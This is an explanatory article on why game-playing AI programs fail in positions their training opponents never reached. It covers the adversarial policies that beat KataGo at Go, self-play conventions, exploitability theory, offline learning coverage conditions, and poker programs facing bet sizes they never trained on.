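# Strategies nobody plays: gaps in what game-playing AI learns from its training opponents

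## How game-playing programs get their training opponents

Game-playing programs learn from experience, and their training opponents determine most of that experience. If all the opponents share certain habits, many legal positions never come up in training, and a program can fail in those positions even if it beats everyone in ordinary games. A well-documented case comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacking program solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at a strength well above that of the best human players. Yet one of the researchers, a Go novice, beat the attacker, and the attacker ranked only about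 17 kyu, a beginner's level, over some 2,300 games on a public server.

### Learning from games

A policy is a player's rule for choosing moves. It gives every legal move a probability in each situation. The player receives rewards during the game or only at the end, and learns by changing the policy to raise the expected total reward. In *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) write this quantity as the expectation of Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, Go or two-player poker, the players' payoffs always add up to zero. In a fully cooperative game, all players receive the same reward.

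*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, a 2021 study of DeepMind's chess program, describes how the program learns by playing itself. A neural network starts with random settings. For any position, it outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of how the game will end. A search guided by these outputs then runs 800 simulated continuations and usually finds a slightly better move than the network would have picked alone. The program plays both sides this way and stores the positions, and training adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the final results. Every 1,000 training steps, a newer network replaces the one playing the games. KataGo learns in much the same way.

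Training doesn't correct the network's errors in positions that never appear in its stored games. This isn't always a problem. Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions, so every program has seen almost none of them and relies on applying what it learned from others. It becomes a problem when what the network learned elsewhere gives a wrong answer and the mistake never hurts its results in training.

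Coverage means how much of the game's positions and strategies the training data contains. A chess program that trains only on games opening with the king's pawn, for example, has poor coverage of queen's-pawn openings. A coverage gap is a region of legal play that training rarely or never visits, so the program's behaviour there is untested. One probable example is the "flying dagger", a very complicated opening pattern in the corner of the Go board. In *Flying dagger tesujis*, KataGo's author David Wu, writing as lightvector (2021), explored the pattern using specially trained programs and found lines that were blind spots for programs "trained without aid". KataGo then trained on hand-built positions from the pattern. For *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) later trained a new program without those positions. According to the project's website, *Adversarial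 policies in Go*, the old weakness seemed to be back when the professional Ryan Li opened with the flying dagger. That is a single game, and the new program also used a different kind of network, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

### Where the opponents come from

Some programs begin by learning from records of human games. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) recounts that AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top Go professional in a match, learned from expert games before it played against itself. DeepMind (2019) also trained AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II, to imitate anonymised human games first. Imitation alone produced an agent that beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent 95% of the time.

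Human records are narrow because people copy one another. A convention is a way of playing that a population shares although the rules do not require it, and chess openings are full of conventions. White has twenty legal first moves. Entropy measures how evenly players spread their choices among these moves. It is zero when everybody plays the same move and 4.32 bits when all twenty are equally common. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* reports an entropy of 0.33 bits for recorded games from 1400 to 1800, nearly all of which open with the king's pawn, and 1.87 bits for top-level play at the end of the twentieth century, equivalent to an even choice among fewer than four moves.

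Some of this concentration reflects good sense, since many first moves are poor, and some may reflect the small early sample of only 135 games. But reputation also matters. Players long considered the Berlin Defence, one of Black's replies to the Ruy Lopez opening, slightly worse than the usual pawn move to a6. It became highly fashionable after the grandmaster Vladimir Kramnik championed it. A program that learned from older records would have had few examples of the defence, for reasons that had little to do with its merits.

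In self-play, a program trains against current or past copies of itself instead of learning from human game records. TD-Gammon learned backgammon this way in the 1990s, and AlphaZero later learned chess and Go with no knowledge beyond the rules. Such a program develops its own habits rather than inheriting human ones. In three separate training runs, the entropy of AlphaZero's first-move preferences in chess started at the maximum of 4.32 bits and fell to between 2.76 and 3.02 bits. That is still more varied than human play, although random noise added during training accounts for some of the figure.

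In the Ruy Lopez, two of four AlphaZero runs ended with 92.8% and 88.9% of their preference on the Berlin Defence. The other two ended with 89.2% and 85.8% on the pawn move to a6 and less than 8% on the Berlin. There is little theoretical difference between the replies, so the preference looks like a convention that arose within a single run, without a population of people to establish it. Each of these programs would spend most of its Ruy Lopez practice on one defence and little on the other.

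It is less clear how much harm this does. Two per cent of a very large number of games is still a lot of games, and AlphaZero's designers worked against the narrowing by having the program choose its early moves at random from the better candidates. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero convincingly beat the leading chess engine Stockfish from each of the most common human openings, and presents this as a sign of broad mastery. The test fairly answers the worry about openings, but every starting position in it was one that people already like to play. Randomly varying single moves is also unlikely to uncover a long plan that looks bad until its last step, and the attack on KataGo takes more than a hundred moves to set up.

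Programs commonly train against several past versions of themselves as well as the current one. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes this as a guard against overfitting to one opponent, and population-based training as the same idea extended to many different policies. A league, which goes further, is a set of training agents with different opponents and aims, including frozen past versions. Some are exploiters, which train to find weaknesses in other agents and need not be strong in general. AlphaStar's league is the standard example.

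Exploiters widen the range of play, but they search outward from the style of play they start with. AlphaStar's league began only with agents that had learned from human games, as DeepMind (2019) explained when it presented the finished system. Its exploiters could return to that human-like starting point after adding a player to the league, according to KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019). Such an agent can easily reach a weakness a few steps away from human play, but may not easily reach one that requires a style no human would consider. Wang and colleagues gave their Go attacker a random start instead, in part to encourage exploration. Because a random network loses almost every game, they had to train the attacker against a series of increasingly strong KataGo versions.

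### Measuring how beatable a strategy is

Game theory has terms for describing how badly a strategy can fail. A best response is the strategy that scores highest against a given fixed opponent. For example, paper is the best response to someone who always plays rock. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, both players choosing each option a third of the time is an equilibrium.

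Exploitability is how much more a best response wins against a strategy than it would against equilibrium play. For a strategy π in a two-player zero-sum game,

exploitability(π) = maxₛ u(s, π) − v,

where u(s, π) is what a challenger wins on average by playing s against π, and v is what the challenger would win if both sides played an equilibrium. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, with one point at stake. Always answering with paper wins half the games, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25 points. Since v is zero in this game, the exploitability is 0.25.

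Nobody can compute this number exactly for a game the size of Go. An attacker that beats a fixed program gives a lower bound, because a true best response would do at least as well. A failed attack gives no upper bound, because the attacker may just have searched badly.

Results are non-transitive when A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A, as with scissors, paper and rock. Similarly, the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats a human amateur, and the amateur beats the attacker. A single rating can therefore mislead, because it places all players in one order of strength, and a program near the top may still lose to a specialist from the bottom.

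### Two senses of convention

Competitors follow conventions out of habit, and an opponent may break one to gain an advantage. If every Go player avoids a certain clumsy-looking formation, a program doesn't need the correct answer to it until someone plays the formation on purpose. Partners follow a convention by agreement, as drivers do when they all keep to the same side of the road. Left and right work equally well if everyone uses the same side, so the danger is a newcomer who doesn't know the convention.

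Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the second sense with a small game. Two players each choose one of ten levers without talking, and both score a point if they choose the same one. In self-play, where copies of one program train together, the copies soon settle on a lever and score every time. Two strangers can only guess, and they match one time in ten. If one lever is worth only 0.9 points, strangers should both pick it, because it is the only lever that stands out and guessing among the other nine scores about 0.11 on average. Self-play never chooses it, because players who practise together can score more by agreeing on any other lever.

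Agents develop stranger conventions in more elaborate games. In *OvercookedV2* (2025), a benchmark set in a shared kitchen, agents trained with copies of themselves learned to signal to each other by placing an ingredient on the middle counter. With an unfamiliar partner, they stalled completely or kept delivering the wrong dish.

The two senses need different solutions. In a two-player zero-sum game, a program that reached equilibrium would be protected against every opponent, including one who plays in a way no one has seen before. In the lever game, both players pulling lever three is an equilibrium, and so is both pulling lever seven, so reaching one doesn't help a player whose partner has learned the other.

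### Rival explanations for a failure

We can infer little about a program's training opponents from a weakness alone. Perfect play in Go is far out of reach, so Wang and colleagues assumed that KataGo had weaknesses. But it needs explaining when a program that outplays professionals makes a blunder that a beginner would avoid.

A program may misjudge some positions because it never saw similar ones in training. Wang and colleagues conjecture that this explains the success of a simpler attack, which tricked KataGo, playing without search, into ending the game too early. KataGo won only three of 250 such games, although after its last move it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. The attacker's own network, which had trained on games of this kind, predicted the results almost perfectly, so neural networks can learn to judge them. If missing experience is the cause, adding the missing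 positions to training should fix the problem, including for variations of the attack.

A second possibility is that training covered the region but the program could not represent what mattered in it. Tseng and colleagues lean towards this account of the main attack, which captures a large ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones. They write that Go programs "fail to represent" such rings even after training on numerous examples. If they are right, more examples would teach the program to avoid particular traps, but a slightly altered trap would still work.

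In a 2023 discussion under the LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu proposed a mechanism that draws on both accounts. A group of stones survives as long as it has liberties, the empty points next to it. KataGo's network passes information only between neighbouring points, layer by layer, so the easiest way for it to count liberties is to keep a running sum along the connected stones. This works for a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring the sum can loop around and include the same liberties twice. A correct method exists but uses more of the network's capacity. Wu estimated that large rings of the relevant kind occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, too few for training to favour the correct method. Wu was more than 70% confident that network design and scarce data together were the main reason for the miscounting.

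Tseng and colleagues tested the network-design part of this idea by building a Go program on a different type of network. Ring attacks beat that program too, so they began to suspect self-play itself, because training against a single opponent with identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration. Another commenter under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* suggested that network design and self-play could both contribute. A network that cannot recognise rings in general might learn to guard against them in one corner of the board, lose to them in the next, and forget the first lesson while learning the second.

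The post's title suggests a third explanation, that the program was never superhuman in that part of the game. A rating averages over the opponents the program faced and the positions they reached, so it can hide a region of ordinary weakness even where training data was plentiful. Wu said in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* in 2024 that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". One commenter on the post objected that people had not found the winning method themselves, because it came from an algorithm that used roughly 7–14% of KataGo's own training compute. The post's author replied that chess players routinely prepare with computers and still get the credit for winning.

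That dispute is partly about the meaning of "superhuman", but the explanation can also be tested. If the program is merely weak in some part of the game, the weakness should show in positions it often saw in training, and against opponents who are not trying to exploit it.

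## What theory says about positions that are never reached

In a two-player zero-sum game, equilibrium play protects a player against every opponent, which follows from a short argument. Trained programs only approximate equilibrium play, and they do so least reliably in positions that training never reached.

### Why no opponent can beat an equilibrium strategy

Let u(μ, ν) be the first player's average winnings when that player follows strategy μ and the opponent follows ν. Yan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games*, give the condition for an equilibrium pair (μ*, ν*). In this notation it is

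u(μ, ν*) ≤ u(μ*, ν*) ≤ u(μ*, ν), for every μ and every ν.

The guarantee comes from the right-hand half. The opponent cannot gain by leaving ν*, and because the game is zero-sum, the first player's payoff cannot fall when the opponent does so. So μ* earns at least v = u(μ*, ν*) against every ν. If both sides have the same options, v is zero, and equilibrium strategies "beat or tie all other agents" (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019, *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*).

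The guarantee is modest. Someone who plays rock, paper and scissors at random with equal probability can still lose ten rounds in a row. Against an opponent who always plays rock, they only break even on average, although playing paper would win every round.

A network has no such protection, because training reduces its average error over the positions in its training games. If an opponent brings about some kind of position a thousand times as often as the training games did, the network's errors there count a thousand times as much in the match as in training. If that kind of position never came up in training, the errors there can be arbitrarily large even when the average error is very low.

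### Equilibrium play off the expected path

Even an exact equilibrium does not require good play everywhere. *Subgame Perfection*, a textbook chapter, explains that a Nash equilibrium can rest on promises that nobody would keep if the time came. In its example, adapted from the economist Reinhard Selten's chain store paradox, the owner of a coffee van is thinking of parking near a university where a coffee chain already trades. The chain threatens a ruinous price war if the van comes. If the owner believes the threat and stays away, neither side gains by changing its plan alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if the van did come, the chain would do better to share the customers than to carry out its threat.

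In a zero-sum game, the inequality above limits how bad play at unreached positions can be. For example, an opponent might be able to either end the game in a draw or continue to a position where the program picks the result. If the program can pick a win or a draw there, planning to pick the draw is still consistent with equilibrium, because the opponent gains nothing by continuing. If the options are a win or a loss, planning to pick the loss breaks the equilibrium, because the opponent would then continue. An equilibrium strategy can therefore fail to exploit an opponent's mistake, but it can't let the opponent gain from making one. Even this limit disappears in positions that the program could reach only through moves of its own that it never makes. Its play there can be arbitrarily bad, and this will show only if someone sets up the position by hand.

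Subgame perfection is a stricter standard that requires strategies to form an equilibrium in every subgame, whether or not play reaches it. A subgame consists of a position and everything that can follow from it. In a finite game where players take turns and hide nothing, one can find subgame perfect strategies by choosing the best move at each final decision and working backwards. This requires visiting every position, which is easy in noughts and crosses but infeasible in Go.

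### Rock and paper without scissors

A population can settle on a bad strategy if nobody plays the strategy that beats it. Suppose everyone in a group plays only rock or paper. Paper beats rock and ties with itself, so they all end up playing paper. A best response chosen from the group's own strategies can then only tie. But in the full game, scissors beats paper every time, so paper's exploitability is one point per round, the maximum.

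The group would also misjudge rock, which looks useless until scissors appears. Balduzzi and colleagues make the general point that an agent that seems worse than another may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed. Ratings do not reveal such a cycle either. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) finds that the results of three players who mix only rock and scissors form a nearly consistent ranking.

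The double oracle algorithm fixes the problem by adding best responses in rounds. McMahan, Gordon and Blum developed it in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003) for problems such as planning a robot's route past hidden sensors. Each player starts with a few strategies. The algorithm finds an equilibrium of the small game limited to these strategies, then searches the full game for each player's best response to that equilibrium. It adds these responses to the small game and repeats until neither player can gain. In rock-paper-scissors, starting from rock alone, this takes three rounds.

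| Round | Strategies in the small game | Equilibrium of the small game | Best response in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | Paper |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Paper | Scissors |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | A third each | Nothing gains, so stop |

The algorithm must eventually stop, because a finite game has finitely many deterministic strategies and every unfinished round adds a new one, but this can take a very long time. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, describe a game in which two players each name a number and the higher number wins one point, or two points if it is higher by exactly one. The best response is never more than one above the highest number so far, so the algorithm works through the numbers one at a time. If the players spell out their numbers in 20 binary digits, the game is small to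 write down but has about a million numbers to work through. Zhang and Sandholm add that in practice tens or hundreds of rounds usually produce strong play, even in very large games.

The method also assumes that someone can find the best response, which is a more serious limitation for trained programs. McMahan and colleagues could use exact planning algorithms because their robot had a map and a list of possible sensor positions. In a game like StarCraft, researchers instead train a network to stand in for the best response, as in the methods called policy-space response oracles. If that network only ever tries rock and paper, it won't find scissors in round 2, and the algorithm will stop there as if nothing beat paper.

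### How often chance finds a long plan

Rock-paper-scissors has only three moves, so no one overlooks any of them. In a longer game, the missing strategy may be a long plan, and random moves added during training would in principle produce it eventually.

Suppose a winning line needs five unusual moves, and the training opponents try each of them 1% of the time. If these choices are independent, the full line occurs with probability 0.01⁵, or once in 10 billion games on average. A program that trains on 100 million games would have about a 1% chance of ever reaching the end of the line.

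The result depends heavily on the assumption that the moves are independent. If the training opponents instead make the first unusual move 1% of the time and then each of the next four moves half the time, the line occurs once in 1,600 games, or 62,500 times in the same training run. Opponents that follow through on unusual plans are therefore far more useful here than opponents that make isolated unusual moves.

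Learning can also make this sequence of moves rarer. If the first four moves weaken a player's position and only the fifth makes up for the loss, the training opponents will learn to avoid those four. If the probability of each move in the sequence drops to 0.1%, the expected number of visits falls from 0.01 to one ten-millionth.

Search can reduce the number of unusual moves that have to happen by chance. If the program's search detects the danger once three of them are on the board, the 100 million games contain about 100 examples. That may be enough, provided the program can still escape at that point.

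### Learning from a fixed set of games

Theorists have worked out exactly what data a learner needs when it receives a fixed set of recorded games and cannot play any more. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, studied games that move through a series of states. In each state both players choose an action, and the two actions together determine the reward and the chances of each next state. Cui and Du compared three conditions:

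- **Single strategy concentration:** the data cover everything that can happen when both players follow an equilibrium.
- **Unilateral concentration:** the data cover everything that can happen when one player follows the equilibrium and the other does anything at all.
- **Uniform concentration:** the data cover every state and every pair of actions.

In a two-player game where each player picks one of ten actions once, the payoffs fill a table of 100 cells. If the equilibrium is a single action for each player, the three conditions require data on 1 cell, 19 cells (the equilibrium's row and column) and all 100 cells, respectively. The first two numbers rise when the equilibrium mixes several actions. With three actions for each player, they are 9 and 51, while the third stays at 100.

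Data on the equilibrium alone would be enough for a learner with no opponent, because the learner can treat unfamiliar actions as bad and stay with what the data support. Cui and Du use a two-by-two game to show why this fails against an opponent. The row player wants a high number and the column player wants a low one.

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| **a₂** | 0 or 1 | 0.75 |

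The data contain any number of examples of three cells but none of the bottom-left one. If the missing payoff is 0, the only equilibrium is a₁ against b₁. If it is 1, the only equilibrium is a₂ against b₂. Both cells are in the data, yet the learner cannot tell which one is the equilibrium. If the players hedge by choosing each action half the time, their combined exploitability is 0.25 whichever payoff is correct, and no other pair of strategies guarantees less. So data on the equilibrium and all but one of the deviations from it can still be too little to identify the equilibrium.

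Cui and Du measure coverage with a number they call unilateral concentrability:

C* = min over (μ*, ν*) of max { d(s, a, b | μ*, ν) / d(s, a, b | data), d(s, a, b | μ, ν*) / d(s, a, b | data) }.

Here d(s, a, b | μ, ν) is the probability that players following μ and ν reach state s at a given step and choose actions a and b, and d(s, a, b | data) is the same probability in the recorded games. The maximum is over all steps, states, actions and deviating strategies μ and ν, and the minimum is over equilibria, so C* is the value for the best-covered equilibrium if there are several. In the ten-by-ten game, data spread evenly over the 19 necessary cells give C* = 19. C* is at least a million if one of those cells makes up only a millionth of the data, and infinite if one is missing.

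When C* is finite, Cui and Du's algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium. It estimates payoffs cautiously for each player, low for the player trying to maximize them and high for the player trying to minimize them. The combined exploitability of the resulting strategies is at most about √(C*SABH³/n), ignoring constants and logarithms, where S is the number of states, A and B are the numbers of actions available to the two players, H is the number of steps and n is the number of recorded games. If C* is ten times larger, the algorithm needs ten times as many games for the same guarantee. In a closely related setting, Yan and colleagues later replaced the product AB with the sum A + B and proved that no method can do much better.

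Unilateral coverage requires little data in a one-move game, but the amount grows exponentially with the length of the game. Take a game of ten turns, five for each player, with ten choices at every turn and an equilibrium that never randomises. Of the 10 billion possible games, one has both players following the equilibrium throughout, and 199,999 have at least one player doing so. Each additional pair of turns multiplies the 199,999 by about ten, so no collection of Go games could come close to unilateral coverage.

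As self-play approaches an equilibrium, it produces mostly games in which both sides play close to that equilibrium. Cui and Du proved that this kind of data is insufficient. Their result does not apply directly to self-play, because a self-play program chooses which games to play next, while their learner has a fixed dataset. But it suggests why more of the same self-play might not help, since it would add examples of play that the data already covers.

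Unilateral coverage is necessary only in the sense that no weaker condition is enough for every game, as Cui and Du showed. A weaker condition may still be enough for a particular game, and *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Bai and Jiang, 2023) gives one. In its analysis, a gap in the data for one deviation does little harm if another, well-covered deviation does nearly as well against the same opponent. The paper's condition is never stricter than unilateral coverage and is sometimes much easier to meet, though in the worst case the two are the same.

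Another objection is that nobody can check the condition, because C* compares the data with play around the equilibrium, which the learner is still trying to find. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, call this the "Curse of the Unknown Optimum". Their remedy, introduced in *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026), is to start from a known reference policy. The data must cover what happens when one player deviates and the others keep to the reference, which the learner can estimate directly. However, *Beyond Pessimism* (2026), on zero-sum games, still assumes the older condition, unilateral coverage.

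The remedy changes the game so that the condition can be checked. Every player, including the deviating one, is penalized for straying from the reference policy, and a larger parameter η makes the penalty weaker. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best response in the altered game makes any action at most e^η times as likely as the reference does. At η = 1, if the reference takes an action once in a million times, the best response takes it less than three times in a million. A real opponent faces no such penalty and can take that action every time. Raising η allows larger deviations, but the error bound grows exponentially with η. The approach suits systems that will face opponents similar to the reference, but offers little protection against an opponent who deliberately searches for unusual actions.

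### Whether stronger players form fewer cycles

All this would matter less if non-transitive results became rare among strong players. A program could then train against fewer kinds of opponent as it improved, because beating the best of them would mean beating the rest.

Balduzzi and colleagues proved that any symmetric zero-sum game between agents splits into a transitive part, where the result of a match depends only on the difference between the two agents' ratings, and a cyclic part, where each agent's wins and losses cancel out across all opponents. Self-play works well in a transitive game because an agent that beats its latest version also beats all the earlier ones. In a cyclic game, self-play can keep returning to earlier strategies without producing a stronger agent overall.

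In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) added that the amount of cycling depends on skill. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, with skill as its height and cycling as its width. The top is widest at low to middling skill and narrows towards the strongest play. It must be narrow at the very tip, because perfect players cannot beat one another on average, but how far below perfection the narrow part begins is an open question.

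To test the idea on board games, Czarnecki and colleagues built about 1,000 agents per game from two standard search methods. They varied the agents' strength by changing the search depth, and included some agents that tried to lose. They then found an equilibrium among all the agents, grouped the agents it used into the top cluster, and repeated the process with the rest. Large clusters indicate a lot of cycling. The clusters were largest at middling strength and small near the top, including in Go, though only on a 3×3 board. In Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing resources among several battlefields, the clusters instead kept growing as play improved.

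Czarnecki and colleagues proved that full-sized Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In their construction, each player first spells out an identity number with its stones, and the two then play to a prearranged result. These strategies are terrible ways to play Go, so cycles could still be rare among strong strategies.

Human games show this pattern too. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, analysed more than a billion online games and found the most cycling at ratings between 1300 and 1700, roughly where most players are, and less above and below that range. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern for Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

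The evidence from trained agents and from human players leaves out strategies that nobody plays. Czarnecki and colleagues' board-game agents differed in search depth and random seed, but none had trained to exploit another. People learn from the same books and from each other. Cebra and Strang (2024), in *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors*, show that similarity alone can make a population look transitive. If small changes in an agent produce small changes in its results, then its advantage over a similar agent is nearly equal to the difference between their ratings. Halving the spread of the population typically divides the mean square of the transitive part of the results by 4 and that of the cyclic part by 16. The main exception is a population gathered around an equilibrium in the interior of the strategy space, such as the even mix in rock-paper-scissors,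 where cycles can persist.

Strong players who share conventions would therefore produce an orderly ranking even if the game had many cycles among strategies they don't play. Their ratings would not reveal the coverage gap that those conventions leave.

The evidence needed to refute the claim depends on how strictly one reads it. Czarnecki and colleagues' simplest model sorts strategies into layers, and everyone in a higher layer beats everyone in a lower one, so members of a cycle must share a layer. If a very strong program belongs to a cycle with weak players, as Wang and colleagues found in Go, that layer stretches almost from the bottom of the skill range to the top, and we can infer little from the model about the program's safety. The clustering version is harder to refute because it allows individual upsets, requiring only that each cluster as a whole do at least as well as those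 below it. Clusters that stay large at high skill would be evidence against it if the sample included agents trained to exploit strong players. Cycles made up entirely of strong all-round players would be stronger evidence, because no member could be dismissed as a specialist.

### What the theorems leave open about networks

Cui and Du's theorem treats every state separately, so data about one state give no information about the payoffs in another. Networks generalize across positions, and Zhang, Bai and Jiang's analysis allows for this. It compares how inconsistent a network's estimates can be in the positions an opponent creates with how inconsistent they can be in the positions in the data. Estimates are consistent if the value of each position equals the immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of what follows. A position that never appeared in the data can still count as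 covered if every version of the network that is consistent on the data is also consistent elsewhere.

Checking this would mean comparing all the functions a network could represent, and no one has a practical way to do that for a large network. Zhang and colleagues also have to assume that some setting of the network gives nearly consistent estimates both on the data and under deviating play. The theorem therefore excludes by assumption the possibility, raised by the ring-shaped groups in Go, that the network cannot represent what matters.

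The theorems also leave out search, which can correct a network's mistake or build on it. They describe when a guarantee is possible, so a program without one may still play correctly. The five-move line has 0.01 expected visits, but the training record alone isn't enough to tell whether the network would handle it, so someone has to play the line against the program to find out.

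## Measuring poker programs against bets they never trained on

Researchers can measure a coverage gap more directly in poker than in most games. A poker program's designers usually know exactly which bet sizes it trained on, so a tester can choose other sizes. The tester can also look up how likely the program is to fold, call or raise with every hand it might hold. Because results are counted in chips, the tester can measure how much a weakness loses as well as detect it.

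The standard test game is heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker for two players. One player starts each hand with a forced bet called the big blind, and the other puts in half as much, the small blind. Each player gets two private cards. There are four rounds of betting, with three public cards dealt before the second round and one more before each of the last two. A player can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet, check if there is nothing to match, or raise by any number of their remaining chips. If nobody folds, the best five-card hand wins.

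Researchers state results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, and all the poker figures below use that unit unless another is given. A player who folds every hand loses 750, because they give up the big blind in half the hands and the small blind in the rest. Professionals consider a win rate of 50 large.

Limit hold'em, where all bets have a fixed size, has about 10¹⁴ decision points, few enough that researchers can compute a best response exactly. No-limit hold'em has more than 10¹⁶⁰, so they can only find a lower bound on a program's exploitability, as with the trained attackers in Go. *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response, a method that finds such a bound with little computation.

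### Solving a smaller game

Until 2016, the designers of the most successful no-limit poker programs all started by simplifying the game. The simplified version allowed only a handful of bet sizes, usually fractions of the pot, and grouped hands of similar strength and potential. The program had to play all the hands in a group identically. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that this reduced the 10¹⁶⁰ situations of the real game to about 10¹⁴.

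The program then played the simplified game against itself, usually with a method called counterfactual regret minimization. For every decision, the method keeps a running total of how much more each action would have earned than the program's strategy at the time. In the next round of training, the program chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. If the totals are 6 for calling, 2 for raising and −3 for folding, it calls three-quarters of the time, raises a quarter of the time and never folds. The average of these strategies approaches an equilibrium, but only of the simplified game.

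In a real match, opponents can make off-tree bets, meaning bets of a size missing from the simplified game. The program has no strategy for these, so it translates each one into a nearby size and responds to that instead. One common rule takes the two closest sizes in the simplified game, A and B, and treats a bet of x as A with probability

f(x) = (B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x)),

and otherwise as B, where all sizes are fractions of the pot. Suppose an opponent bets 100 chips into a pot of 500, and the closest options are a check and a bet of a quarter of the pot. Then x is 0.2, A is 0 and B is 0.25, so the program treats the bet as a check one time in six.

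### Claudico and the off-tree problem

Claudico, which used this rule, played 80,000 hands against four of the best human specialists in April and May 2015. It lost by about 92 per hand, which was statistically significant at the 90% level but not at 95%. Ganzfried, one of the program's designers, describes the match in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015).

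In one hand, Claudico held an ace and a four of the same suit and had put in close to 10,000 of its 20,000 chips. It then folded, although it needed only about a 25% chance of winning to make a call worthwhile and had about 33% against its opponent's pair of nines. The program had earlier translated a raise into a smaller one, so it looked up the strategy for a hand in which it had put in only about 7,000 chips. In another hand, an opponent raised by slightly less than the smallest raise in the simplified game. The translation rule had about a 3% chance of treating this as a call, and did so. Claudico later folded a good hand after putting in three-quarters of its chips.

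Ganzfried reviewed the log files of both hands with Doug Polk, one of the four professionals. They agreed that Claudico's plays would have been reasonable if the pot had been the size its strategy was built for. Ganzfried argued that a better translation rule would not remove the problem, because any simplified game small enough to solve has gaps between its bet sizes. Some other programs made corrective bets to bring the pot back to a familiar size, but these were bets they would otherwise have avoided.

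Polk considered this Claudico's biggest weakness, though nobody measured how much of the loss it caused. The designers had little chance to notice it before the match because they had tested the program only against programs from the 2014 computer poker competition, where an earlier version had beaten every opponent. Most of those programs also played fixed approximations of equilibrium and, unlike the professionals, did not look for their opponents' mistakes.

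### How local best response works

Local best response plays ordinary hands of poker against the program under test, with full access to the program's probabilities. It works as follows:

1. At the start of a hand, it treats all the hands the program could hold as equally likely. There are 1,326 possible pairs of cards, of which 1,225 remain once it removes its own two cards.
2. After each action by the program, it multiplies the probability of each hand by the chance that the program would take that action with that hand. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.
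3. On its own turn, it calculates its chance of winning, w, if nobody bets again. It does this by dealing every possible combination of the remaining public cards.
4. It values a call at w × pot − (1 − w) × c, where c is the number of chips needed to call. Folding is worth zero.
5. For each raise of b chips that it considers, it looks up how often the program would fold, F. It also works out its chance of winning, w′, against the hands with which the program would not fold. The raise is worth F × pot + (1 − F) × [w′ × (pot + b) − (1 − w′) × (c + b)].
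6. It picks the option with the highest value, or folds if no option is worth more than zero.

For example, suppose the pot is 100 chips, there is nothing to call and w is 0.4. Checking is worth 40 chips. If the program would fold to a bet of 100 chips 60% of the time, and w′ is 0.25, betting is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (0.25 × 200 − 0.75 × 100) = 50 chips. So local best response bets, even though it would usually lose if the program called.

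Since these are all legal moves, the method's average winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability. The bound can be far below the true value, because the method looks only one action ahead and assumes nobody will bet afterwards.

Local best response sometimes wins more when its choices are restricted. Lisý and Bowling showed this with an opponent who always calls. The best response to that opponent is to wait until all the cards are out and then bet everything when ahead, which wins about 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response won only 34, because it bet everything as soon as its chance of winning passed 50%. When they made it check or call through the first two rounds, it won 49. They therefore tested each program against local best response under several restrictions.

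### What the competition programs lost

Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the annual competition: two versions of the University of Alberta's Hyperborean, plus Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in 2016. The 2016 winner was not ready in time. They also tested a fifth program that did not group hands. To make this feasible, its designers allowed only four actions (fold, call, bet the pot and bet everything) and cut the starting chips from 200 big blinds to 100.

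The table shows how much local best response won per hand. In every row but the first, it had to check or call through the first two betting rounds. The 56 bet sizes in the last row range from a twentieth of the pot to about 95 times the pot, plus an all-in bet.

| Options for local best response | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 | Ungrouped hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
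| Fold or call | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
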